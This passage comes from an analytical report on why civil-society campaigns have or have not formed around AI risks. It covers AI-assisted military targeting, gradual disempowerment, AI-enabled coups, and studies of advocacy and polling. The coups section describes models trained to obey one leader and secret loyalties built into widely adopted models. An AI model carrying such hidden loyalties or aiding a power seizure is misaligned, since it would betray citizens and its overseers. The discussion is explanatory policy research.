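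In the same statement, Stop Killer Robots calls Lavender "not an autonomous weapon" because a human decides on each strike. The campaign still condemned the system, but mainly used it as a further argument for a treaty on autonomous weapons. Diplomats made the same distinction. Opinio Juris' *Do AI Decision Support Systems 'Support' Humans in Military Decision-Making* (2024) explains that decision support systems were not a formal topic in the UN talks because, in theory, people make the targeting decisions. Liu argued that the image of killer robots, which had once mobilized governments, was now "distorting and narrowing the debate".

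The campaign's definition of the problem seems to have made AI-assisted targeting a marginal concern. Campaigners had asked governments to regulate a kind of weapon, and Lavender is software for analysing data. Their demand for "meaningful human control" was broader, though, and gave them a ready argument against officers who rubber-stamp targets.

Novelty and secrecy are weaker explanations for the delay. The technology was not entirely new, since Google employees had protested in 2018 against Project Maven, which used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. Secrecy probably mattered more, because the public learned about Lavender only when journalists described it in April 2024. Even after that, campaigners who knew about the system kept it separate from their main demand.

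Stop Killer Robots now includes targeting and decision-support systems in its mandate, though a treaty on autonomous weapons remains its main goal, according to its executive director, Nicole van Rooijen, in the coalition's *Annual Report 2025*. In June 2026, Human Rights Watch joined the coalition in asking for an immediate moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions, in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. Access Now's *Joint statement on AI in warfare* goes further and asks companies to stop supplying such systems. It lists 137 organizations, including Amnesty International, and 165 individuals, among them dozens of Google employees. JURIST reported on the statement in *Civil society coalition warns AI warfare erodes humanitarian law safeguards* (2026).

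The American air campaign against Iran, which began in February 2026, helps explain the size of that statement. Human Rights Watch says that US forces reportedly used the Maven Smart System, which includes Anthropic's Claude model, to identify priority targets. But Stop Killer Robots had widened its mandate before the Iran war, so Gaza is a more likely reason for the change. In a 2025 submission to the UN, the group said it was "horrified" by reports of the systems used in Gaza. Van Rooijen had also just taken over as director, and a new director may be more willing to change a mandate.

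Campaigners can now point to victims, but they still find it hard to assign blame. Radeljić (2026), in *Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza*, argues that responsibility is split among software designers, data engineers, commanders and politicians, which lets each of them evade it. Liu thinks this problem may be less severe than it is with autonomous weapons, because a human made the decision. Both could be right, since an officer can be legally responsible for a strike even when outsiders cannot find out what the software's output was.

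The demand is also harder to define than a ban on one kind of weapon. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), points out that armies use decision support at many stages, from setting goals to assessing damage, as well as for supplies and maintenance. Anyone proposing a rule has to specify which uses it covers. Governments can answer that a person already makes the decision. Supporters of the software say it can help officers choose a weapon that will harm fewer civilians.

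No international forum was dedicated to the subject when Blanchard and Bruun wrote. They considered adding it to the talks on autonomous weapons, where diplomats already have relevant expertise. SIPRI notes that some people think the mandate for those talks already covers it. But the talks concentrate on weapons that act without human intervention, and any country can block a decision there. A new forum could take a broader view, though its members would first have to agree on what to discuss. Governments held informal exchanges on military AI in Geneva in June 2026, where campaigners could present their demands, but these were not treaty negotiations.

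Specialists had been asking for wider attention before the large organizations acted. The Asser Institute's *Experts urge immediate safeguards on military use of AI Decision-Support systems* reports a call from legal scholars for urgent regulation. Their call and Liu's article show that the issue had advocates, so a lack of them cannot explain its earlier neglect.

### A slow loss of influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their future without any AI rebelling against them. Economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because neither can function without human work. For over a century, about 60 percent of American economic output has gone to pay for labour.

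If AI could do nearly all the work people do better and more cheaply, a company that kept its staff would lose business to one that replaced them. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to care what its citizens wanted. Companies enriched this way could spend money to influence politics and public opinion, making the change harder to reverse. People might stay comfortable but have little say or, in the worst case, no longer be able to afford basic necessities.

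If people permanently lost influence over where civilization is heading, everyone would be a victim, but many might not feel like one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes people who remain numerous and prosperous while this happens, and notes that recognizing the loss would require judging which kinds of influence matter. There is also no obvious culprit, because the harm comes from millions of decisions that most people don't consider wrong, such as a manager buying software to keep up with a competitor.

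Kulveit and colleagues offer some proposals but write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process. *Position* (2026) proposes a "token tax" on the use of AI, named after the small units of text that models process. The paper compares a future state funded by AI revenue with countries funded by oil, which have little need of their citizens' labour. It claims that most people in such countries live in abject poverty. That is not true of Saudi Arabia or Oman, but the comparison is more accurate about citizens' political influence. It also exposes a problem with the tax, since a government that relied on the proceeds would depend on AI companies in just the way Kulveit and colleagues fear. To avoid this, the paper proposes passing the tax early, while governments still need their citizens.

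Only a few small groups work on the problem:

- AHA Labs (2026) wants to measure gradual disempowerment and says that science has no reliable way to do so yet.
- Luke Drago, who co-wrote a series of essays on the economic side of the argument, co-founded a company, Workshop Labs, to combat disempowerment. According to MATS's *Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine*, he has since moved to another AI company.
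- Humans in Control (2026), a grassroots group founded that January, says AI should help people and not replace them. Its main goal, however, is an international agreement not to build AI that people cannot control.

The idea may lack a campaign simply because it is new. Kulveit and colleagues published their paper in January 2025, whereas academics had warned about autonomous weapons for years before a campaign began. Unions and the Freeze AI coalition also campaign on jobs, so their staff may think they are already dealing with the problem. Some of the practitioners Carpenter studied made the same assumption about children born of wartime rape. But a union can win severance pay or retraining for its members without addressing how governments change when they no longer need workers.

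Experts also disagree about the danger. The career-advice organization 80,000 Hours says in its profile *Gradual disempowerment* that if the risk is real, it is unclear what anyone could do about it. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that scenarios of gradual disempowerment include feedback that worsens the problem but leave out feedback that would slow it, such as protest and political conflict. As a result, he argues, they describe a society that slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition.

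The votes against data centres and the walkouts of 2026 support Jedlička, since people did organize as AI spread. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that these protesters still had votes, wages and the ability to strike, and that their paper is about what happens after those no longer give people influence. Present evidence cannot settle this, so a cautious organization has some reason to wait.

### Seizing power with fewer helpers

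*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could help a few people, or even one, take over a country. A coup today needs the cooperation of soldiers, police and officials, and many attempts fail because some of them refuse. Advanced AI could do much of their work, and would not refuse if its developers had trained it to obey one leader. Someone inside a company could also build a secret loyalty into a model that governments and armies then adopt. Or a small group could keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan, hack and design weapons.

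The risk of AI-assisted coups looks in some ways well suited to a campaign. Almost everyone already opposes coups, the culprit would be a person with a clear motive, and the victims would be the citizens of a particular country. Davidson and his co-authors also made concrete demands: that developers forbid AI from helping with coups and audit models for secret loyalties, and that several parties share access to the most powerful systems. At least one company has accepted part of this remedy without a public campaign. Anthropic's published principles for Claude already forbid it to help anyone seize absolute and illegitimate control.

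80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* places the use of AI to concentrate power among the most serious problems in the world, yet very few people seem to work on it. 80,000 Hours estimates that about 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, but only tens on each of many other risks. By publishing profiles of these subjects, it has acted as a gatekeeper for researchers and donors in its own community. Nothing suggests that a large civil liberties or democracy organization has done the same for the public.

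An unclear remedy therefore does little to explain why extreme power concentration has no campaign, though it may explain this well for gradual disempowerment. Uncertainty about who would seize power seems more important. *New 80k problem profile extreme power concentration*, a forum post, reports that some people who fear a deliberate takeover worry mostly about the head of an AI company and others about a head of state. A campaign against company heads would ask governments for more control over companies, which could help a head of state take over. A group that named a sitting president would also look partisan, and it would be accusing the president of a crime that had not yet happened.

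Organizations could see AI-assisted coups as another group's responsibility. Groups that defend elections may regard secret loyalties in software as a technical matter, while AI safety groups may think of coups as ordinary politics. Secrecy makes this worse, because outsiders know little about how companies use their best models internally or which AI systems armies have bought. Sceptics can also argue that AI cannot yet replace soldiers and officials, so a would-be dictator still needs many people to obey.

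### Telling the explanations apart

Most of these explanations predict that no campaign exists today, but they make different predictions about what will happen next and what people inside the organizations would say.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The issue is new | Organizations adopt it within a few years, though the argument and evidence have hardly changed |
| It looks like another group's business | Staff call it important but name a different organization that should handle it |
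| The remedy is unclear | Interest rises soon after someone drafts a specific bill or treaty clause |
| Experts doubt the risk | Staff cite the disagreement, and adoption follows new evidence |
| Secrecy hides it | A leak or court disclosure brings in organizations that had shown no interest |

AI-assisted targeting offers a partial test of the secrecy explanation in the last row. Journalists revealed Lavender in 2024, and the campaign widened its mandate the following year, which fits that explanation. But the same reports described people dying, so visible harm may have mattered more than the disclosure. A leak about a model with a secret loyalty, discovered before anyone had used it, would be a much better test because it would involve disclosure without visible harm.

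Researchers could repeat Carpenter's focus groups without waiting for a leak, asking staff from unions, civil liberties groups and democracy organizations about these two dangers. If participants had never heard of the dangers, doubt about the evidence could not have been their reason for not campaigning. Researchers could also show some participants a draft token tax or a rule on auditing models, to see whether a specific demand made them more willing to act.

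An organization may also have considered the risk and sensibly decided not to campaign on it. Amnesty International has limited staff, and people are already dying in strikes planned with the help of AI. Moving researchers from those cases to a hypothetical coup could do more harm than good, particularly if nobody knows what would prevent one. Such a decision should leave records, like a memo comparing the options or a plan to reconsider when the evidence improves.

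Research can also be a better first step than a public campaign, as it was for the Red Cross with blinding lasers. The few people now studying gradual disempowerment and AI-enabled coups may be doing similar groundwork, but most of them have no large organization like the Red Cross ready to use their findings.

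## Case collections and experiments on what makes advocacy work

A single campaign can succeed or fail for reasons specific to it, such as a sympathetic senator or a badly timed scandal. Some researchers have therefore compared many disputes over AI, tested messages on legislators, or asked the public which dangers it fears. Most of this work covers issues that people were already campaigning on, so it is more useful for explaining framing and policy than for explaining why a danger like gradual disempowerment has no campaign.

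### Forty-three disputes

Pi and colleagues compared 43 disputes, from a passenger's complaint about an airline chatbot to the March 2023 letter asking for a pause in AI development. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, for words such as "protest", "petition" and "lawsuit", which returned 296 results. After adding cases from two academic reviews and the news and removing duplicates, they had 87 candidates. They kept a case only if identifiable people had made specific demands of an identifiable company or public body, and left out manifestos, scholarly criticism and general complaints online. They stopped adding cases when further ones showed them nothing new.

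One researcher coded every case, recording who complained, about what, by what means, for how long and with what result. Two others each coded half of the cases and compared their results with the first researcher's. The codings differed on 12 cases, mostly because the second coder had found documents the first had missed, and all three researchers settled the facts together. Some errors remain. For example, one table lists the dispute over deepfakes at Westfield High School as ending after two years, while another lists it as ongoing after three.

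Five factors recurred in the disputes that gained or lost momentum:

- **Harm:** whether anyone can document the damage and trace it to a particular decision
- **Coalition and visibility:** whether victims, advocacy groups and others work together and get noticed
- **Cost and alternatives:** what the institution would lose by giving in, and whether it has something else to use
- **Enforcement:** whether a court or regulator can make the institution comply
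- **Framing:** whether challengers can connect one incident to a wider pattern, or find another argument when the first one fails

Pi and colleagues argue that strength in one factor cannot make up for weakness in another. They think tracing the harm matters most at the start and enforcement matters most once the challengers have won.

### A few days or fourteen years

In August 2020, the British government dropped its exam grading algorithm within days, although Prime Minister Boris Johnson had called the results "robust" and "dependable". Students were angry, and the government had an easy alternative because teachers had already submitted their own grades.

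A dispute in Idaho took much longer. The state used a formula to set budgets for people with developmental disabilities under Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. When the ACLU sued in 2012, the state refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret. The plaintiffs could not challenge calculations they weren't allowed to see, so they argued that the state had denied them due process by cutting budgets without giving them a real chance to object. That argument worked, and in a 2017 settlement the state agreed to replace the formula and improve appeals. But it delayed so long that in March 2025 a court held its health department in contempt and appointed a special master to supervise it. The work was still unfinished in 2026.

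The comparison supports the claim about enforcement, because the Idaho plaintiffs had formally won by 2017 and still had to go back to court. It is weaker evidence about the other factors. The grading algorithm affected students across the country, whose parents could vote, while the Idaho formula affected a much smaller group with little political influence. That difference may explain as much of the delay as the lack of an easy replacement does.

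### Two protests at Google

In 2018 more than 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, the company's contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and several resigned. That June Google said it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019 and published principles that ruled out designing AI for weapons.

Employees tried again after May 2021, when Google and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. Hundreds of workers signed letters saying the technology would aid a military occupation. Google says the contract is not for military work and has kept it. According to Pi and colleagues, Google kept it largely because the terms forbid the companies to stop the service in response to boycott pressure or to deny it to particular government bodies.

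The clause surely made withdrawal harder, but it can't be the whole explanation. Google let the Maven contract run out rather than breaking it, and employees could still ask it not to renew Nimbus. The Nimbus contract was also worth far more, and fewer employees appear to have signed the letters against it.

The victory over Maven was limited too. Google dropped its pledge on weapons in February 2025. The Pentagon carried on with other suppliers, and Maven reportedly played a role in the Iran war. The employees changed what their own company did for a few years, which was probably the most they could achieve by threatening to withhold their work.

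### Why the pause letter failed

Pi and colleagues give two reasons why the 2023 letter did not lead to a pause. The harm had not happened yet, so people disagreed about who would be responsible for it and felt little urgency. Its signers also asked the whole industry to give up its commercial direction. They suggest that challengers in such cases may do better to collect evidence and win procedural safeguards first, for instance through freedom of information requests.

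In several other cases in the collection, advocates successfully challenged an anticipated harm, which suggests that the larger obstacle was how much an institution would lose by giving in. San Francisco banned facial recognition when its police said they weren't using it. In August 2021 Apple announced that it would scan photographs on people's phones for images of child abuse before the photographs were uploaded. It paused the plan a month later after privacy groups objected, and eventually cancelled it. New Zealand's government planned to predict which children were at risk, but dropped the plan before putting it into use. In each case one institution could abandon one project without losing much.

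In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) give a reason to doubt that more evidence would have made the letter succeed. They used several language models to break down the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's technology podcast, and had two people check the results for thirty speakers. Optimists and pessimists about extinction seldom disagreed about present facts. Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both think extinction would be unacceptable and agree on what AI can do now. They disagree about how fast its abilities will grow and whether people could recover from a failure. Records of existing harm cannot directly settle such a dispute, although experiments testing particular safeguards might narrow it. However, guests on one podcast are not typical of experts, and are even less typical of legislators.

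Pi and colleagues record the letter's result as symbolic or nil, which is fair if success means that companies paused. They also write that the letter stimulated discussion of regulation and safety audits, so a study of framing might count it as a partial success.

### Disputes that nobody sees

The collection depends on public records, so it contains disputes that reached a court, a regulator or the press. Pi and colleagues acknowledge that it probably favours prominent incidents over quiet ones. It leaves out harms that nobody challenges, as well as cases such as a company fixing a hiring tool after one private complaint. The study therefore cannot show whether traceable harm makes people organize, because everyone in the collection had already organized.

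Because the researchers chose cases for variety, the share that succeeded doesn't show how often challenges succeed in general. Fifteen of the 43 cases concern biased or unfair decisions about individuals, and only two, the pause letter and a hunger strike outside Anthropic's office, concern the general race to build more powerful AI. The researchers also derived the five factors from the same cases they use them to explain. A stronger test would be to score new disputes on all five factors before anyone knew the outcomes.

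### An experiment on legislators

An experiment can avoid some of these problems, because researchers decide at random who receives which message. Schiff and Schiff describe one in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023). Working with an AI think tank, they emailed more than 7,300 state legislative offices in the United States in late 2021. There were six versions of the email, which combined three kinds of content with two themes:

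| | Competition between countries | Ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Story | Rivalry between the United States and China | Robert Williams's wrongful arrest in Detroit |
| Expert information | Facts and a fact sheet | Facts and a fact sheet |
| Comparison email | Background on the think tank | Background on the think tank |

All the emails invited legislators to a webinar about AI. The researchers counted an office as engaged if somebody clicked a link to more material, registered for the webinar, or attended it. Expert information raised engagement by 28 percent relative to the comparison email, and stories raised it by 34 percent. The difference between the two was too small to show that either worked better.

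Ethical and competitive themes did equally well. This is mildly surprising for theories that emphasize identifiable victims, because a story about an innocent man's arrest seems to have attracted no more interest than one about China. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024), the researchers' own summary, reports that this held for both parties. Offices were more likely to respond in states that had not yet passed a law on AI, and in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions. Campaigners may therefore have to choose between the legislatures that most need information and those with enough staff to read it.

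The experiment gives good evidence on how to get a legislative office's attention for a new subject, but it did not test whether attention leads to a law. An assistant can click on a link in a second, and may do so because the email looks wrong. Legislators voting on a bill have to consider what party leaders, donors, opponents and voters want, and none of these groups had any reason to care about a free webinar. The experiment also took place a year before ChatGPT made AI familiar.

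### How AI bills become partisan

Jacobson and colleagues looked at what happens after legislators start paying attention. They surveyed 129 legislators from 44 states, about 2 percent of those they contacted, and studied four sets of bills that became law between 2019 and 2022. They identified four choices that can cause a partisan divide.

| Trigger | Tended to unite the parties | Tended to divide them |
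|---|---|---|
| Definition of the problem | Secrecy, privacy or an unfamiliar "black box" | Racial bias |
| What the law requires | Notice and consent | Stronger duties, such as reporting applicants' race |
| Who takes part | Academics, and industries that AI threatens | Civil rights groups on one side and business on the other |
| Policy area | Government use of technology in general | Areas where the parties already have fixed positions |

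Idaho's 2019 law on software that estimates whether defendants are safe to release before trial shows several of these at work. The first version required proof that the software was free of bias. Some legislators denied that any bias existed, so the Republican sponsor dropped that requirement but still required the software to be open to public inspection. Bail companies strongly supported the bill because software that helped people go free without paying bail threatened their business. The ACLU also interested some sceptical legislators by telling them about the trouble Idaho had got into with its Medicaid formula. The lawsuit over that formula thus helped to change another law long before its plaintiffs received what the state had promised them. The bill passed unanimously.

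Both parties in Illinois supported a 2019 law that made employers tell applicants when AI would analyse their video interviews. Two years later, a small group of Republicans voted against an amendment that required some employers to report the race of the people they interviewed and hired.

The sharpest contrast is between two bills in Colorado. In 2021 twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported a bill on discrimination in insurance, ten insurance associations opposed it or asked for major changes, and it passed on a party-line vote. A year later some of the Republicans who had opposed it supported a bill to limit facial recognition. Six academics had spoken or written in favour of the second bill, and only two witnesses opposed it. Its sponsors had also combined rules for police with rules for schools, so the debate was not only about crime. Jacobson and colleagues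 call this "subsystem shopping", meaning that advocates choose which established policy area to attach a new issue to.

The survey suggests the parties already differed on regulation and autonomous weapons, though 76 percent of Democrats and 70 percent of Republicans agreed that AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern. Sixty-seven percent of Democrats wanted formal regulation, compared with 38 percent of Republicans. Sixty-five percent of Democrats thought the risks of autonomous weapons outweighed the benefits, compared with 29 percent of Republicans. The gap on autonomous weapons is large, but smaller gaps mean little because the sample included only about 40 Democrats.

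These four cases can't separate the effects of the triggers, because the two Colorado bills differed in subject, witnesses and the businesses they affected. Academics may also be more willing to testify on a bill that is already uncontroversial. And since every bill studied became law, the cases don't show which triggers kill a bill. A larger study is consistent with these cases on at least one issue. According to its co-author Chinnu Parinandi in Niskanen Center's *Making AI policy*, it examined legislators' votes on 181 state bills, and Jacobson and colleagues cite its finding that the parties divide over consumer protection. Colorado's later retreat from its duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination fits this pattern. Parinandi called the study's data, which end in 2022, already dated.

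### What the public fears

Job loss is the top worry in most polls about AI. Anthropic (2026) published a YouGov survey of 51,993 Americans, conducted in November and December 2025. Respondents rated 20 possible harms, and 64 percent were at least somewhat worried about losing jobs to AI. The next most common worries were becoming unable to think without AI (56 percent) and misinformation (52 percent). More people worried about criminals, terrorists or governments misusing AI than about AI "going rogue". Anthropic sells AI and lobbies on its regulation, but other pollsters have found similar worry about jobs. Pew Research Center (2026) reports that 73 percent of adults under 30 expect AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next twenty years, up from 61 percent in 2024.

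How the public ranks AI risks depends on the question. In an April 2026 Fox News poll, 63 percent of voters said AI was bad for privacy and 56 percent said it was bad for jobs (Balara 2026, *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*). In a Politico poll cited in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, electricity costs ranked above job loss, and support for a new data centre nearby fell from 37 to 23 percent if it would add $5 to a monthly energy bill.

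These rankings match organized advocacy only loosely.

| Concern | What polls show | Organized activity |
|---|---|---|
| Job loss | 64% worried, the most common fear (Anthropic) | Unions, often bargaining one industry at a time |
| Dependence on AI for thinking | 56% worried (Anthropic) | Hardly any campaign of its own |
| Children's safety | 52% want more than minimal government involvement (Anthropic) | Parents' lawsuits, state laws |
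| Electricity use | 61% concerned in a Reuters/Ipsos poll (BusinessWorld) | Hundreds of local groups |
| AI escaping control | Less common than fear of misuse (Anthropic) | Protest groups, wealthy donors, state laws |

Job loss is the most instructive mismatch between public worry and organized advocacy. Hollywood's writers won limits on studios' use of AI after a five-month strike in 2023, but they had a union, a contract to negotiate and employers who needed them back. Most workers who fear for their jobs have none of these, and no single decision-maker could protect them all. Anthropic's figure also counts everyone who was even "somewhat worried", and widespread but mild worry may produce less activity than the anger of a few hundred people living beside a proposed data centre.

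Experts' priorities match campaigns no better. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to choose the three of 24 risks that concerned them most for 2025 to 2030. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, which 26.8 percent chose, followed by the centralization of power, with 23.5 percent. There was little consensus, since random choices would have given each risk 12.5 percent. The centralization of power still ranked above disinformation, which 22.1 percent chose, but the use of AI to seize power has no comparable campaign.

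Public worry may influence politicians even without a campaign. Schiff, in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, used statistical models to test whether changes in public discussion came before changes in federal policymakers' discussion. Policymakers followed the public on AI in general, but only when people talked about its economic side, not its ethics. That seems to conflict with the email experiment, in which ethics did just as well. Both results could hold if politicians listen to ethical arguments from organizations but don't pick them up from public conversation. In that case, organized advocacy would matter more for algorithmic bias than for jobs. But events in the news could also move the public first and politicians later, without either influencing the other.

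### Clear harm or a vague problem

The case collection and the study of state bills have different implications for campaigners. Pi and colleagues find that challengers do better when they can point to definite harm and the institution that caused it. Jacobson and colleagues suggest that the parties cooperate more easily while the problem remains vague, because details remind legislators of old disputes.

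Part of the difference comes from where the decisions were made. Many of the 43 disputes went to court, where a plaintiff has to show an injury and name a defendant. A bill's sponsor needs votes from legislators who may disagree about what the injury is. But the Take It Down Act had named victims and a specific crime, and only two House members opposed it, so a specific harm does not divide the parties by itself. It seems to divide them when it is part of an argument they were already having, such as the one over racial discrimination in the United States.

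A campaigner can present Williams's arrest as a story about race, careless policing or secret technology, and each version leads to a different bill. The email experiment showed that his story could get legislators' attention, but it didn't show which version would have won their votes.
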